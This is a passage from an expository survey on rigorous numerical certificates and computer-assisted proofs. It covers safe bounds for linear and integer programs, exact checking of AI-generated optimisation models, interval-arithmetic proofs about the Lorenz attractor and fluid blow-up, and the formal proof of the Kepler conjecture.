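
Murray proved his theory in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks formal proofs step by step. The proof assumes that the spectral norm exists and has nine standard properties, and relies on the usual axioms of Rocq's library. He developed it with Claude Code and ChatGPT and audited the definitions, assumptions and main theorem statements himself. The certifier that produced the measurements is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines, also written with these tools. No formal proof covers this program, so its correctness has to be taken on trust. On the three image networks, its exact-arithmetic core reproduced the outputs of the verified Dafny certifier.

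The trusted base also includes the assumption that each operation in the network rounds as IEEE 754 prescribes. Murray found that TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, replaces results below 2⁻¹²⁶ with 0 in single precision and offers no supported way to turn this off. He therefore ran his experiments in different software. He also derived larger error terms that cover this behaviour but has not yet checked the derivation in Rocq. The extra terms are negligible at single precision. Specialised hardware that merges several operations or accumulates sums in another format would need its own analysis.

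TorchLean, a framework for neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, addresses this mismatch differently, with an executable formal definition of single-precision arithmetic. A proof and a run of the network can therefore refer to the same operations. The proof applies to other hardware only if that hardware follows the definition, including its order of additions.

Jia and Rinard also suggest restricting the weights and the values passed between layers to multiples of fixed steps, so that rounding errors can be removed. Every exact sum of products is then a multiple of some known step. If that step is 0.01 and the computed sum is certain to be within 0.004 of the exact one, rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.01 recovers the exact sum. Different machines then get the same result whatever order they add the terms in, and the deployed network matches the one in the proof. However, the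 network has to work well with these restricted numbers, and in 2020 researchers had studied how to train and verify such networks much less than ordinary ones.

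## Tests of bounds reported by optimisation solvers

MIPVerify, one of the verifiers that issued false robustness certificates, relies on a floating-point optimisation solver. Such a solver looks for the smallest or largest value of a quantity under given constraints. A user can substitute a proposed solution into the constraints to check that it satisfies them. Showing that no better solution exists takes other evidence, because the claim covers every possible solution.

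In a *linear program*, where the objective and the constraints are linear, the evidence is a list of multipliers, one for each constraint. Take the problem of minimising x subject to 3x ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ x ≤ 10. Multiplying the first constraint by a number y ≥ 0 gives 3yx ≥ y. If 3y ≤ 1, then x ≥ 3yx ≥ y, because x ≥ 0. Every such y is a lower bound on the minimum, and the best is y = 1/3. This principle is *weak duality*. The multipliers form a *dual solution*, which is *feasible* if it meets its own constraints, here y ≥ 0 and 3y ≤ 1.

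Solvers round numbers and allow small violations of constraints. Suppose a solver returns y = 0.3334. Then 3y is 1.0002, slightly above the limit of 1, and the supposedly proven lower bound of 0.3334 is higher than the true minimum, 1/3.

### The Neumaier–Shcherbina bound

In 2004, Neumaier and Shcherbina, in *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming*, published a cheap repair. It keeps the faulty y and subtracts the most that the violation could matter:

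x = 3yx + (1 − 3y)x ≥ 0.3334 − 0.0002x ≥ 0.3334 − 0.0002 × 10 = 0.3314.

This bound is valid because x is at most 10. An upper bound on the minimum needs a point that provably satisfies the constraints. The point x = 0.3334 does, so the minimum lies in [0.3314, 0.3334].

In general, the problem is to minimise cᵀx subject to Ax ≥ b and 0 ≤ x ≤ u. For any y ≥ 0, let d = c − Aᵀy. The entries of d are the *reduced costs*, and a negative one means that y violates a dual constraint. Every feasible x then satisfies

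cᵀx ≥ bᵀy + Σⱼ min(dⱼ, 0) · uⱼ.

The program replaces any negative entry of the floating-point y with 0, then treats y as exact. It rounds Aᵀy up and everything else down, so that rounding can only lower the bound. The check needs no approximate inverse, and its main computation is one multiplication by Aᵀ, which is fast for sparse problems.

Looser limits on the variables give a weaker bound. If x could be as large as a million, the same y would prove only x ≥ −199.67, and with no upper limit on x it would give no bound. *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming* describes a method that corrects the dual solution itself. In the example, lowering y to 0.3333 makes it feasible and proves x ≥ 0.3333 without using x ≤ 10.

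Christian Jansson also published rigorous bounds for linear programs in 2004, and he and Keil later tested such bounds on NETLIB, a public library of linear programs. *Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices* (2007) extends the idea to a class of problems with curved constraints. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) uses a similar repair for semidefinite programs, whose unknowns include matrices. It uses a proven bound on the size of the solution to account for all rounding and data errors.

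### A sign error in the published formula

The 2004 paper contained sign errors in a version of the formula for constraints with both lower and upper limits. Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues found the errors after their own optimisation package produced contradictory results, as they report in *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima*. They list more than thirty works that cite the 2004 paper and know of no earlier report of the errors.

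They tested the formula on a small portfolio problem with four variables, once with the original objective and once with its sign reversed.

| Objective | True minimum | Bound from the published formula | Bound from the corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14,666.67 | −30,333.34 | 14,526.39 |
| Sign reversed | −18,000 | −3,022.57 | −18,962.81 |

The faulty formula gives a valid but very loose bound with the original objective, but with the reversed objective it gives a "lower bound" far above the true minimum. Careful rounding does not prevent this error, because the program correctly encloses the value of the wrong formula. Guilbeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the bound directly in interval arithmetic, which is simpler and gives tighter bounds.

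They also warn about variable limits that are not part of the problem. If a user assumes x ≤ 10 only to compute the bound, but the best solution has x = 50, the bound may be false for the problem as stated.

### False bounds in graph colouring

A tiny error can matter a great deal when the answer must be a whole number. Graph colouring seeks the fewest colours needed to colour the vertices of a network so that connected vertices have different colours. Vertices of the same colour form a *stable set*, meaning that no two are connected.

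A dual solution gives each vertex a weight so that no stable set weighs more than 1. Each colour then accounts for a weight of at most 1, so the number of colours is at least the total weight. In a ring of five vertices, for example, a stable set has at most two vertices, so each vertex can have weight 1/2. The total weight is then 2.5, so the ring needs at least three colours.

In *Safe Lower Bounds For Graph Coloring* (2010), Held, Sewell and Cook used the commercial solver Gurobi to compute this bound for queen16_16, a standard test graph. The solver returned 16.0000000000001315. Rounding up gives 17, but a colouring with 16 colours is known.

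One remedy is to multiply the weights by a large number K, round them down to integers and then use only integer arithmetic. If no stable set has a total integer weight above K, the sum of all the integer weights divided by K is a valid bound. For 1,000 vertices and 32-bit integers, rounding lowers the bound by less than 0.0005. The integer weights are a short certificate, but it is hard to check because finding the heaviest stable set is NP-hard.

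The method finished on 119 of 136 standard graphs within three days each, with a geometric mean time of 6.5 seconds. To see how much accuracy was lost to rounding, Held and colleagues also solved the final linear program for each graph exactly. When both were rounded up to whole numbers, the safe bound equalled the exact one in all 119 cases. The floating-point value was slightly too large on many graphs, including queen16_16, but Held and colleagues found no incorrect bound in earlier publications.

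Using exact arithmetic throughout would have been impractical because the method has to solve thousands of linear programs. The final one for the graph wap02a took 34 hours in exact arithmetic and 10 minutes in double precision. The safe method also improved several known bounds. For a random graph with 1,000 vertices, it raised the lower bound on the number of colours from 17 to 73, while the best known colouring used 83.

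### Exact integer programming

In an *integer program*, some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers usually use *branch and bound*. They first ignore the whole-number requirement and solve the remaining linear program, whose minimum is a lower bound for the original problem. If a variable comes out as 4.3, they split the problem into two cases, one with values up to 4 and one with values from 5, and repeat. They discard a case when its lower bound shows that it cannot beat the best solution found so far. If a computed bound is slightly too high, the solver can therefore discard the true optimum. Neumaier and Shcherbina give an example on which many of the leading solvers of the time failed, and note that such failures occur even when all the numbers involved are small integers.

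*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes the exact mode added to the open-source solver SCIP in version 10.0. This mode reads the coefficients as exact fractions, then does much of its work in floating-point arithmetic with directed rounding. For most lower bounds, it uses either a shift based on the variables' limits or a corrected dual solution. If these fail, or if an exact result seems likely to help, it solves a linear program exactly. *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis in a Numerically Exact* (2024) applies the same rounding to the step where the solver deduces tighter limits on variables from the constraints.

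The exact mode can also write a certificate in a format called VIPR, which allows three kinds of argument:

- The certificate may add up known inequalities with non-negative multipliers. From 3x ≥ 1, the multiplier 1/3 gives x ≥ 1/3.
- It may round an inequality whose variables and coefficients are integers. If x is a whole number, x ≥ 1/3 becomes x ≥ 1.
- It may split into cases. If a bound holds when x ≤ 4 and also when x ≥ 5, it holds for every whole number x.

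Checkers for these certificates include a C++ program and a program formally verified in the proof assistant HOL4. According to Hojny and colleagues, writing and checking a certificate together take no longer than solving the problem.

Before branching, SCIP simplifies the problem in a step called presolving, and a VIPR certificate covers only the simplified problem. A second certificate confirms that the final solution satisfies the original constraints, but it does not rule out that presolving removed a better one. Separate certificates for presolving exist only for problems with yes/no variables and integer data.

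Hojny and colleagues tested the exact mode on the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set, with three runs per problem and a two-hour limit. They compared it with ordinary SCIP and with a reduced version without the features that the exact mode still lacks. At least one of the three settings solved the problem in 350 runs, and all three did in 153.

| Setting | Solved, out of 350 | Mean time, 350 runs | Mean time, 153 runs |
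|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 161 | 2,731 s | 798 s |
| Floating-point, reduced | 235 | 1,059 s | 223 s |
| Floating-point, default | 342 | 255 s | 118 s |

The means are shifted geometric means. Exact solving is about three to four times slower than inexact solving with the same features. The rest of the roughly tenfold slowdown against the default setting comes from missing features, and further development could reduce this part.

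### Rounding sums of squares

Many inequalities involve polynomials. One way to prove that a polynomial is never negative is to write it as a sum of squares, for example

x⁴ − x + 1 = (x² − 1/2)² + (x − 1/2)² + 1/2.

Expanding the right-hand side is enough to check this. To find such an identity, a solver looks for a symmetric matrix Q such that the polynomial equals zᵀQz, where z = (1, x, x²). Q must be *positive semidefinite*, meaning it has no negative eigenvalue. Factorising Q then gives the squares. Solvers for this task typically use floating-point arithmetic (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, *Certification of Real Inequalities*, 2014), so the matrix they return fits the polynomial only approximately.

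Allamigeon and colleagues refer to methods by Peyrl and Parrilo and by Kaltofen and colleagues that combine numerical and exact computation. The basic method has three steps:

1. Replace each entry of the computed matrix with a nearby fraction.
2. Adjust the entries until the coefficients match exactly. In the example, the coefficient of x² is Q₂₂ + Q₁₃ + Q₃₁, which must be 0. If the fractions are 1.0001, −0.4999 and −0.4999, they add up to 0.0003, and subtracting 0.0001 from each gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5.
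3. Confirm in exact arithmetic that the adjusted matrix is positive semidefinite.

The third step succeeds if the adjustments are smaller than the smallest eigenvalue of a nearby valid matrix. In the example, that eigenvalue is about 0.29, much larger than the adjustments.

The method needs a *strictly feasible* solution, a valid matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive. None exists if the polynomial is zero at some real point x₀. At that point zᵀQz = 0, so every valid Q has 0 as an eigenvalue, and an arbitrarily small error can make that eigenvalue negative. For example, matching the coefficients of (x² − 2)² = x⁴ − 4x² + 4 leaves one free number, t = −Q₁₃, and Q is positive semidefinite only if 2t − 4 ≥ 0 and t² ≤ 4. The only solution is t = 2, so any error in t, however small, makes Q invalid.

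Rounding to the nearest whole number would solve this example, but other problems may need entries that are irrational or hard to guess. If a slightly weaker bound is acceptable, it is easier to add 0.001 to the polynomial. Any t from 2 to about 2.0002 then works, which proves that the original polynomial is never below −0.001. But a proof may not be able to give up even 0.001. Allamigeon and colleagues discuss an inequality from the proof of the Kepler conjecture, in which a function that must not be negative has a minimum below 0.001.

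### Exact fractions compared with intervals

That inequality also contains square roots and an arctangent, so exact fractions alone cannot prove it. Interval arithmetic can handle such functions, but a single evaluation over the whole six-dimensional domain gives a lower bound of −0.87, which is far too low. Allamigeon and colleagues therefore approximate the difficult functions from below and above with simpler ones, and use sums of squares for the resulting polynomial problems. Interval certificates cover more kinds of function than exact certificates, but they usually need some slack to absorb the width of the intervals, whereas exact certificates can prove statements with no slack, such as that a minimum is exactly 1/3.

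Certificates for these bounds differ in size. A safe dual bound for a linear program with a million constraints needs a million doubles, or 8 megabytes, and the checker reads the problem data roughly once. Exact fractions can take up much more space than doubles. For an integer program, the certificate also has to record the whole search, whichever arithmetic the solver used.

*Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) splits the n = 8 case of a problem about families of sets into 38 parts and produces a VIPR certificate for each. Earlier work had solved this case with exact SCIP, but a certificate of that run would have taken more than a terabyte. The official checker accepted all 38 certificates in 1,970 seconds of processor time, and the longest took 356 seconds. No certificate covers the argument that the 38 parts together make up the whole problem.

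### Certificates for AI-written optimisation models

Language models can turn a written description into an optimisation model, but the resulting program may run without errors and still encode the wrong problem. *ModelEquivBench* (Zhu and Xu, 2026) compares each generated model with a reference model and reports separately whether the two have the same feasible solutions, rank those solutions in the same order, and have the same optimal value and best solutions.

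The certificate proves that every solution of one model satisfies a constraint of the other by listing multipliers that derive this constraint from the first model's constraints. For example, multiplying x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1 by 1 each and adding the results gives x + y ≤ 2. A single solution of the first model that violates the constraint disproves the claim. The certificate for the optimal value of a linear program is a feasible point and a feasible dual solution with exactly equal objective values.

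The verifier recomputes all of this in exact fractions. It ignores the solver's status messages and the language model's text, and it allows no numerical tolerance, so it would reject the dual value 0.3334. It also rejects dual certificates for integer programs, because the linear bound may differ from the integer optimum. If x is a whole number and 3x ≥ 1, for example, the linear bound on x is 1/3 but its minimum is 1.

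Zhu and Xu gave three language models 173 problems, each described in two ways, and allowed one attempt per description. This made 346 tasks for each model.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable optimisation model | 334 | 156 | 196 |
| Usable, but provably different from the reference in some respect | 49 | 35 | 25 |
| Provably the same feasible solutions | 108 | 41 | 84 |
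| Reached the two-minute limit on checking | 70 | 35 | 39 |

A test that only checked whether the code ran would have counted the 109 cases in the second row as successes. Some of these may not be serious mistakes, since a model that states costs in cents instead of euros has a different optimal value but the same best plan. The verifier may also have missed further differences, because even after matching the variables of the two models, it determined in only 35% to 53% of cases whether their feasible solutions agree.

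The verifier's check is exact only with respect to the file that the generated program exports. If the program has already rounded 1/3 to 0.3333, the verifier treats 0.3333 as the intended coefficient. The reference model is also part of the trusted base.

ModelEquivBench did not settle any case that required comparing models with different numbers of variables. In *RPX*, Bai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) address such cases when an AI agent reformulates an existing integer program to make it easier to solve. Their checker accepts a reformulation if the certificate gives a way to turn any feasible solution of the original model into one for the new model that is at least as good, and a way to do the same in reverse. The two models then have the same optimal value, even if their feasible solutions differ.

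For example, suppose goods must pass through two links in a row, which cost 1 and 2 to open. An agent may replace the two decisions with one decision that costs 3. This removes the solutions that open only one link, but those solutions deliver nothing and waste money.

Bai and colleagues tested the checker on one agent-written reformulation of each of the 240 problems in the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set. It accepted all 240 certificates, with a median checking time of 0.312 seconds and a maximum of 57.8 seconds. The median certificate size was 8.46 megabytes, and the largest was 1.06 gigabytes. In one problem, the agent had reduced the number of non-zero coefficients from 27.3 million to 138,331, and the check took 10.1 seconds.

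The checker also rejected all 12,544 certificates that Bai and colleagues had deliberately made invalid. This is good evidence that its roughly 3,900 lines of code work correctly, though nobody has formally verified them. The perfect acceptance rate is little evidence of how often agents reformulate correctly, because Bai and colleagues prepared the certificates after selecting the reformulations. They leave it to future work to have an agent produce both the reformulation and its certificate without help.

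## Case reports of computer-assisted proofs in analysis

Certificates for optimisation problems concern finite lists of numbers, but theorems in analysis often concern a function or the behaviour of infinitely many trajectories over unlimited time. A computer cannot examine these case by case, so mathematicians proceed as they do for differential equations. They first reduce the theorem to finitely many conditions, then have a computer check those conditions with interval arithmetic. The conditions usually concern an approximate object, such as a trajectory or the shape of a flow, which may come from any numerical method.

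Gómez-Serrano notes that the conditions are typically *open*, meaning they stay true when the quantities in them change slightly. For example, "x is less than 1" is open, but "x equals 1" is not. His examples are bounds on difficult integrals, bounds on an operator that are used in a fixed-point theorem (as in the Newton–Kantorovich argument), and bounds on eigenvalues, which determine whether a solution is stable.

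### The Lorenz attractor

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a drastically simplified model of convection:

x′ = 10(y − x), y′ = 28x − y − xz, z′ = xy − (8/3)z.

In simulations, solutions of the Lorenz equations approach a butterfly-shaped set and move around it, and they never seem to repeat. Simulation alone cannot prove that this continues. The distance between nearby solutions grows by a factor of e about every 1.1 units of time on average, so an error of 10⁻¹⁶ reaches size 1 after about 40 units. A stable periodic orbit with a very long period could also look just like chaos in a simulation.

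Warwick Tucker announced a proof in 1999 that the strange attractor exists, and published it in full in 2002. Gómez-Serrano calls it the most celebrated result that interval methods have produced in analysis. Tucker studied the points at which trajectories cross the plane z = 27 and the *return map*, which takes each crossing to the next one in the same direction. He proved three facts:

- A certain region N of the plane returns to itself, apart from a curve of points whose trajectories never come back.
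- Each point of N has a narrow cone of directions, and the derivative of the return map takes each cone into the cone at the next crossing.
- Over many returns, vectors in these cones grow exponentially.

The first fact implies that trajectories stay in the region forever. The growth in the third rules out a stable periodic orbit, because all small differences would shrink near one.

Tucker's program covered N with small rectangles and enclosed the trajectories starting from each one, along with their derivatives, until they returned to the plane. When an enclosure became too large, the program split it and followed the pieces separately, which limited the wrapping effect. It needed to follow each trajectory for only one return, because if every point of N returns to N, every later return also lands in N. The program therefore never had to predict a chaotic trajectory far ahead.

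Splitting does not help near the origin, a fixed point of the equations. Small displacements from it grow at the rate 11.83 in one direction and shrink at the rates 2.67 and 22.83 in two others. Some trajectories from N converge to the origin and never return. A trajectory that enters the origin's neighbourhood at a small distance d from these and leaves at distance r takes about ln(r/d)/11.83 units of time to pass. This time grows without bound as d approaches 0, so no finite number of steps could cover all the trajectories.

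Tucker therefore surrounded the origin with a small cube and changed coordinates inside it to make the equations almost linear, with a proven bound on the remaining difference. The linear system has an explicit solution, in which the more slowly shrinking coordinate is multiplied by about (d/r)^0.225 during the passage, for any d. When an enclosure reached the cube, the program used this solution to find where it came out, then continued step by step.

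Tucker corrected errors that were later found in the program, and the theorem still held. But the episode shows the weakness of a proof whose main evidence is the output of a long program.

In 2018, Fabian Immler checked the numerical part of Tucker's proof with a new solver for differential equations. He formalised the theory of differential equations and return maps in Isabelle, a proof assistant, and proved that the solver's enclosures contain the true solutions. The solver, which uses affine arithmetic, unlike Tucker's program, confirmed Tucker's numerical claims. A reader no longer has to trust Tucker's program, but does have to trust Isabelle and the software that turns the verified algorithm into running code. The analysis inside the cube still depends on Tucker's written argument.

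### Orbits near Neptune and Triton

A finite computation can also prove a result for infinitely many versions of an equation. Capiński and Gidea (2020), in *Arnold Diffusion, Quantitative Estimates and Stochastic Behavior in the Three-Body Problem*, studied a small body, such as an asteroid or a spaceship, that moves under the gravity of Neptune and its moon Triton. If Neptune and Triton moved on perfect circles, a quantity called the energy would stay constant along the small body's orbit. Their real orbits have a small eccentricity ε. Capiński and Gidea proved that for every positive ε up to the observed value, the energy changes along some of the small body's orbits by a fixed amount independent of ε.

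The main tool is a chain of small boxes called *windows*. In one dimension, for example, a map might stretch the window [−1, 1] to [−3, 3]. The image covers the window, so some points of the window land back in it. Some of those land in it again when the map is applied a second time, and repeating the argument shows that at least one point stays in the window forever. To prove this, a computer only has to check that the left end lands to the left of −1 and the right end to the right of 1. These are strict inequalities, so they also hold for every map close enough to this one. In higher dimensions, the image must stretch across the next window in some directions and stay within it in the others.

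Capiński and Gidea built finitely many windows that an orbit can visit repeatedly. Some routes through these windows raise the orbit's energy. The energy change is 0 when the eccentricity ε is 0, so it equals ε times its derivative at some eccentricity between 0 and ε. They used interval arithmetic to prove that this derivative is always larger than a positive constant c, so one trip adds at least cε. About 1/ε trips therefore produce a fixed change, however small ε is. Other routes lower the energy, and an orbit can follow the two kinds in any order, so its energy can change chaotically.

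Earlier work on the problem used numerical experiments without error bounds and assumed the existence of a geometric structure that the new method does not need. The theorem concerns a simplified model in which everything moves in one plane and the small body has no mass. Capiński and Gidea expect the result to hold when small effects are added, which is reasonable for open conditions, but they have not proved this.

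### Blow-up in the Euler equations

The Euler equations describe a fluid without viscosity. Mathematicians have long asked whether a smooth flow can *blow up*, meaning that some quantity, such as the vorticity (a measure of local rotation), becomes infinite in a finite time. In 2014 Guo Luo and Thomas Hou simulated a swirling flow in a cylinder in which the largest vorticity grew by a factor of 3 × 10⁸ near a ring on the wall. A simulation can follow such growth only up to a finite value, so the growth might have stopped later.

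A change of variables turns the question into one about a steady state. The equation u′ = u² shows how. Its solution 1/(T − t) becomes infinite at time T. Write u = w/(T − t) and use the new time s = −ln(T − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches T. The equation becomes

dw/ds = w² − w,

and the blow-up solution is now the constant w = 1. For a fluid, the change of variables also magnifies space around the point where the singularity forms. A flow that keeps its shape while it shrinks and speeds up becomes a steady *profile*.

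Jiajie Chen and Hou computed an approximate profile for the cylinder and proved that a nearby smooth flow follows it all the way to a singularity. They did not have to find an exact profile. Let E measure the distance between the rescaled flow and the approximate profile. In outline, their argument needs an inequality such as

dE/ds ≤ −λE + CE² + δ,

where λ is the rate at which the linear part of the equation damps a disturbance, C bounds the nonlinear part, and δ bounds the profile's residual. If the right-hand side is negative at some value of E, the distance can never grow past that value. Such a value exists when 4Cδ < λ². With λ = 0.1 and C = 10, for example, δ has to be below 0.00025. For δ = 0.0001 the right-hand side is negative at E = 0.002, so a flow that starts closer than 0.002 to the profile stays that close.

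The hard part is proving that λ is positive. The velocity at one point of a fluid depends on the vorticity everywhere, and the distant contributions have no obvious damping effect. Chen and Hou chose a measure of distance that gives extra weight to certain regions and split the linear part in two. They proved damping for the larger piece by analysis. The other piece depends on only finitely many numbers computed from the disturbance, so they handled it by computing approximate solutions of finitely many linear problems.

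Intervals bound the residual of the profile, the constants in the damping estimates and the errors in these approximate solutions. These bounds must hold over the whole domain and in the chosen measure of distance.

Chen and Hou posted the analysis in 2022 and the rigorous numerics in 2023. A SIAM journal published the numerical part in 2025, and a shorter account appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that year. Their theorem requires the wall of the cylinder. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu presented a proof of blow-up for the three-dimensional Euler equations without an external force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) describes the proof as human-readable, written with heavy AI assistance and formalised in the proof assistant Lean.

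### Neural networks as a source of profiles

Ordinary simulation can find only stable profiles. In the equation dw/ds = w² − w, a solution that starts 10⁻¹⁶ away from 1 is a distance of order 1 away by about s = 37. (The instability is harmless here, because it only reflects a slightly wrong guess for T.) Solving w² − w = 0 directly gives w = 1 despite the instability, because it does not require following the solution in time.

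Neural networks can also find approximate solutions for fluid equations. A network represents the unknown profile, and training adjusts its weights to make the residual of the profile equation small at many sample points. In *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (2025), Yongji Wang, Buckmaster, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues used this approach to find new families of unstable profiles, including some for the Euler equations with a boundary and for flow in porous media. They combined the networks with a high-precision optimiser, and for some profiles the accuracy came close to the limit of double precision, which they consider sufficient for a later computer-assisted proof.

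That judgement is plausible, since the test for the cylinder only requires the residual to be below a threshold. But a proof also needs two bounds that training does not supply, one on the residual between the sample points and one on how the linear part of the equation acts on disturbances. If the profile is unstable, some disturbances grow, and the proof has to use a starting flow that avoids them. Mathematicians may replace the network with polynomials that are easier to enclose.

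The 2025 paper did not prove that any of its profiles corresponds to an exact solution. Later proofs for the Navier–Stokes equations do not settle this, since they concern other profiles. The abstract of a talk Buckmaster gave in July 2026, reposted by theHigherGeometer (2026), describes recent work that uses high-precision numerical solutions as the starting point for interval proofs of blow-up.

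Successful proofs show that the method can solve problems that had resisted analysis by hand, but they do not show how often it works. If the damping is too weak or the enclosures are too wide, there is usually no theorem to publish, and outsiders never learn of the attempt. Even a successful proof can take years, as when eight years passed between Luo and Hou's simulation and the first part of the proof.

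### Proofs for the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations add viscosity, which smooths out differences in velocity:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f, with ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f an external force. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that weak solutions, which are allowed to lose smoothness, exist for all time. *Nonuniqueness of Leray–Hopf solutions to the unforced incompressible 3D Navier–Stokes Equation* (Hou, Wang and Yang, 2025) gives a computer-assisted proof that two different solutions of this kind can start from the same state when f = 0.

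Their proof relies on the instability of a profile. They constructed an exact solution that keeps its shape as it spreads out, then examined disturbances of it. In the rescaled time s = ln t, an unstable disturbance grows like e^(λs) for some positive λ. In ordinary time this is t^λ, which tends to 0 as t goes back to 0, so a second solution can start from the same state and gradually separate from the first. They use a computer to prove that such a λ exists, which is an eigenvalue problem of the kind in Gómez-Serrano's list.

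The best-known question about the Navier–Stokes equations is whether a smooth flow can blow up. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal AI system had found a proof that blow-up can occur. According to Quanta Magazine, about 10,000 AI agents worked on it under the direction of mathematicians at the company.

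The theorem in OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* concerns a fluid that starts at rest. A smooth force, confined to a bounded region of space and time, makes the fluid's velocity become unbounded at time 1 while its total kinetic energy stays bounded. The official statement of the problem allows such a force.

Because the force f can be chosen freely, any smooth flow satisfies the equations if f is defined as the residual, meaning whatever remains when the flow is substituted into them. The proof therefore does not need to find an exact solution near an approximate one. The difficulty is making the flow blow up while the residual, with all its derivatives, stays smooth up to and through time 1.

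OpenAI's construction starts from a shrinking vortex. If τ is the time left before the singularity and h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100, the core's radius is proportional to τ^(1/2) and its height to τ^(1/2 − h), while its largest speeds grow like τ^(−1/2 − h). The core's kinetic energy is roughly the speed squared times the volume, or τ^(1/2 − 3h), which tends to 0. Around the core lies a ring-shaped region where this flow alone would need an infinite force. Rapidly oscillating pulses added there draw energy from the surrounding flow, and their transport of momentum cancels the infinite part of the force. Further corrections remove the remaining singular terms one order at a time.

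OpenAI presents this as an analytic argument. None of the titles of the paper's ten sections and three appendices mentions a computation, and the outlined strategy does not rely on interval arithmetic. A lemma could still contain a numerical step, but the machine-checked evidence offered for the theorem is a formal proof in Lean rather than a set of enclosures. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that formalisation and verification took 17 hours with GPT-6 Astra, and that OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

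Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed in late September that the proof was technically correct but found the 166-page manuscript very hard to read. Gómez-Serrano said it "doesn't teach us much" in its present form, but he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

Hansen (2026) argues in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so checking the first gives no assurance about the second. He also proves that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem. This general result has little bearing on a single text, which experts can compare with its formal version line by line. The claimed mismatch matters more, because it would mean that the written argument needs its own review.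 It would not make the theorem false, since the Lean proof is sufficient by itself if its statement matches the official problem.

A person needs to check the formal statement in any case. If it omitted the requirement that the force be smooth, Lean would accept a proof of a far easier theorem, because any flow that blows up solves the forced equations when the force is defined as the flow's residual.

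On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper in which they claim blow-up with no force. Without a force to absorb the residual, the argument again follows the two-step pattern. As Tao describes the strategy, they numerically build an approximate solution that is *discretely self-similar*, meaning it repeats its shape at a sequence of ever smaller scales, and then use rigorous perturbation theory to obtain an exact one. They relied heavily on AI and supplied a Lean formalisation. Tao considers the general strategy clear but says that a properly written proof needs more work.

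Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that, according to the authors' repository, a numerical certificate the proof depends on has not yet been released. Outsiders therefore cannot check that part of the argument with the authors' own data. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported in the days after the announcement that nobody outside the team had yet checked the claim.

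## The Kepler conjecture and machine-checked numerical bounds

Checking a long computation was already a problem in 1998, when Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture. Johannes Kepler had asserted in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills a larger fraction of space than the cannonball pyramid, which fills π/√18, or about 74%. A panel of twelve referees reviewed the proof. Hales (2022) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the review continued for years, "until the referees became exhausted and quit".

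*A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) quotes Jeffrey Lagarias's account that every assertion the referees of the original proof examined in detail was essentially correct. But nobody could reliably check every step, and the full proof appeared in 2006 without complete certification. The editors of the *Annals of Mathematics* then adopted a policy that does not require a line-by-line check of the computer part of such a proof.

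In January 2003 Hales had announced Flyspeck, a project to settle the matter another way, by writing out the whole proof, including its computations, in a form that a proof assistant can check. Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi did most of the work and finished in 2014. Hales estimates the effort at 20 work years, and the proof scripts come to about half a million lines.

### From infinite packings to finite computations

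Flyspeck represents a packing of balls of radius 1 by the set V of their centres, which are at least 2 apart. The theorem is that for every such V there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1, the number of centres within distance r of the origin is at most

πr³/√18 + cr².

A container of radius r has r³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing the bound on the number of balls by r³ gives a bound on the density, π/√18 + c/r. The c/r term allows for balls near the edge of the container and approaches zero as r grows.

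The proof reduces the infinite packing to one ball and its close neighbours. A neighbour whose centre is at distance t, between 2 and 2.52, scores (2.52 − t)/0.52, so a neighbour that touches the ball scores 1 and one at distance 2.52 scores 0. The main task is to prove that the total score around a ball never exceeds 12. It is enough to consider arrangements of at most 15 neighbours.

Suppose some arrangement scores more than 12. Its centres are then the vertices of a planar network, or graph, and the written proof shows that this graph meets a long list of conditions. Hales calls such graphs *tame*. One program lists all the tame graphs, and another uses linear programs to show that none of them comes from a real arrangement of balls. Both the written argument and the linear programs rely on nearly a thousand nonlinear inequalities, which a third program proves with interval arithmetic.

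| Part of the proof | Size | Proof assistant | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written argument | about 300 pages | HOL Light | about 5 hours |
| Tame graphs | 18,762 graphs | Isabelle | a few hours |
| Linear programs | 43,078 programs | HOL Light | about 15 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | over 23,000 pieces | HOL Light | about 5,000 processor-hours |

### Graphs and linear programs

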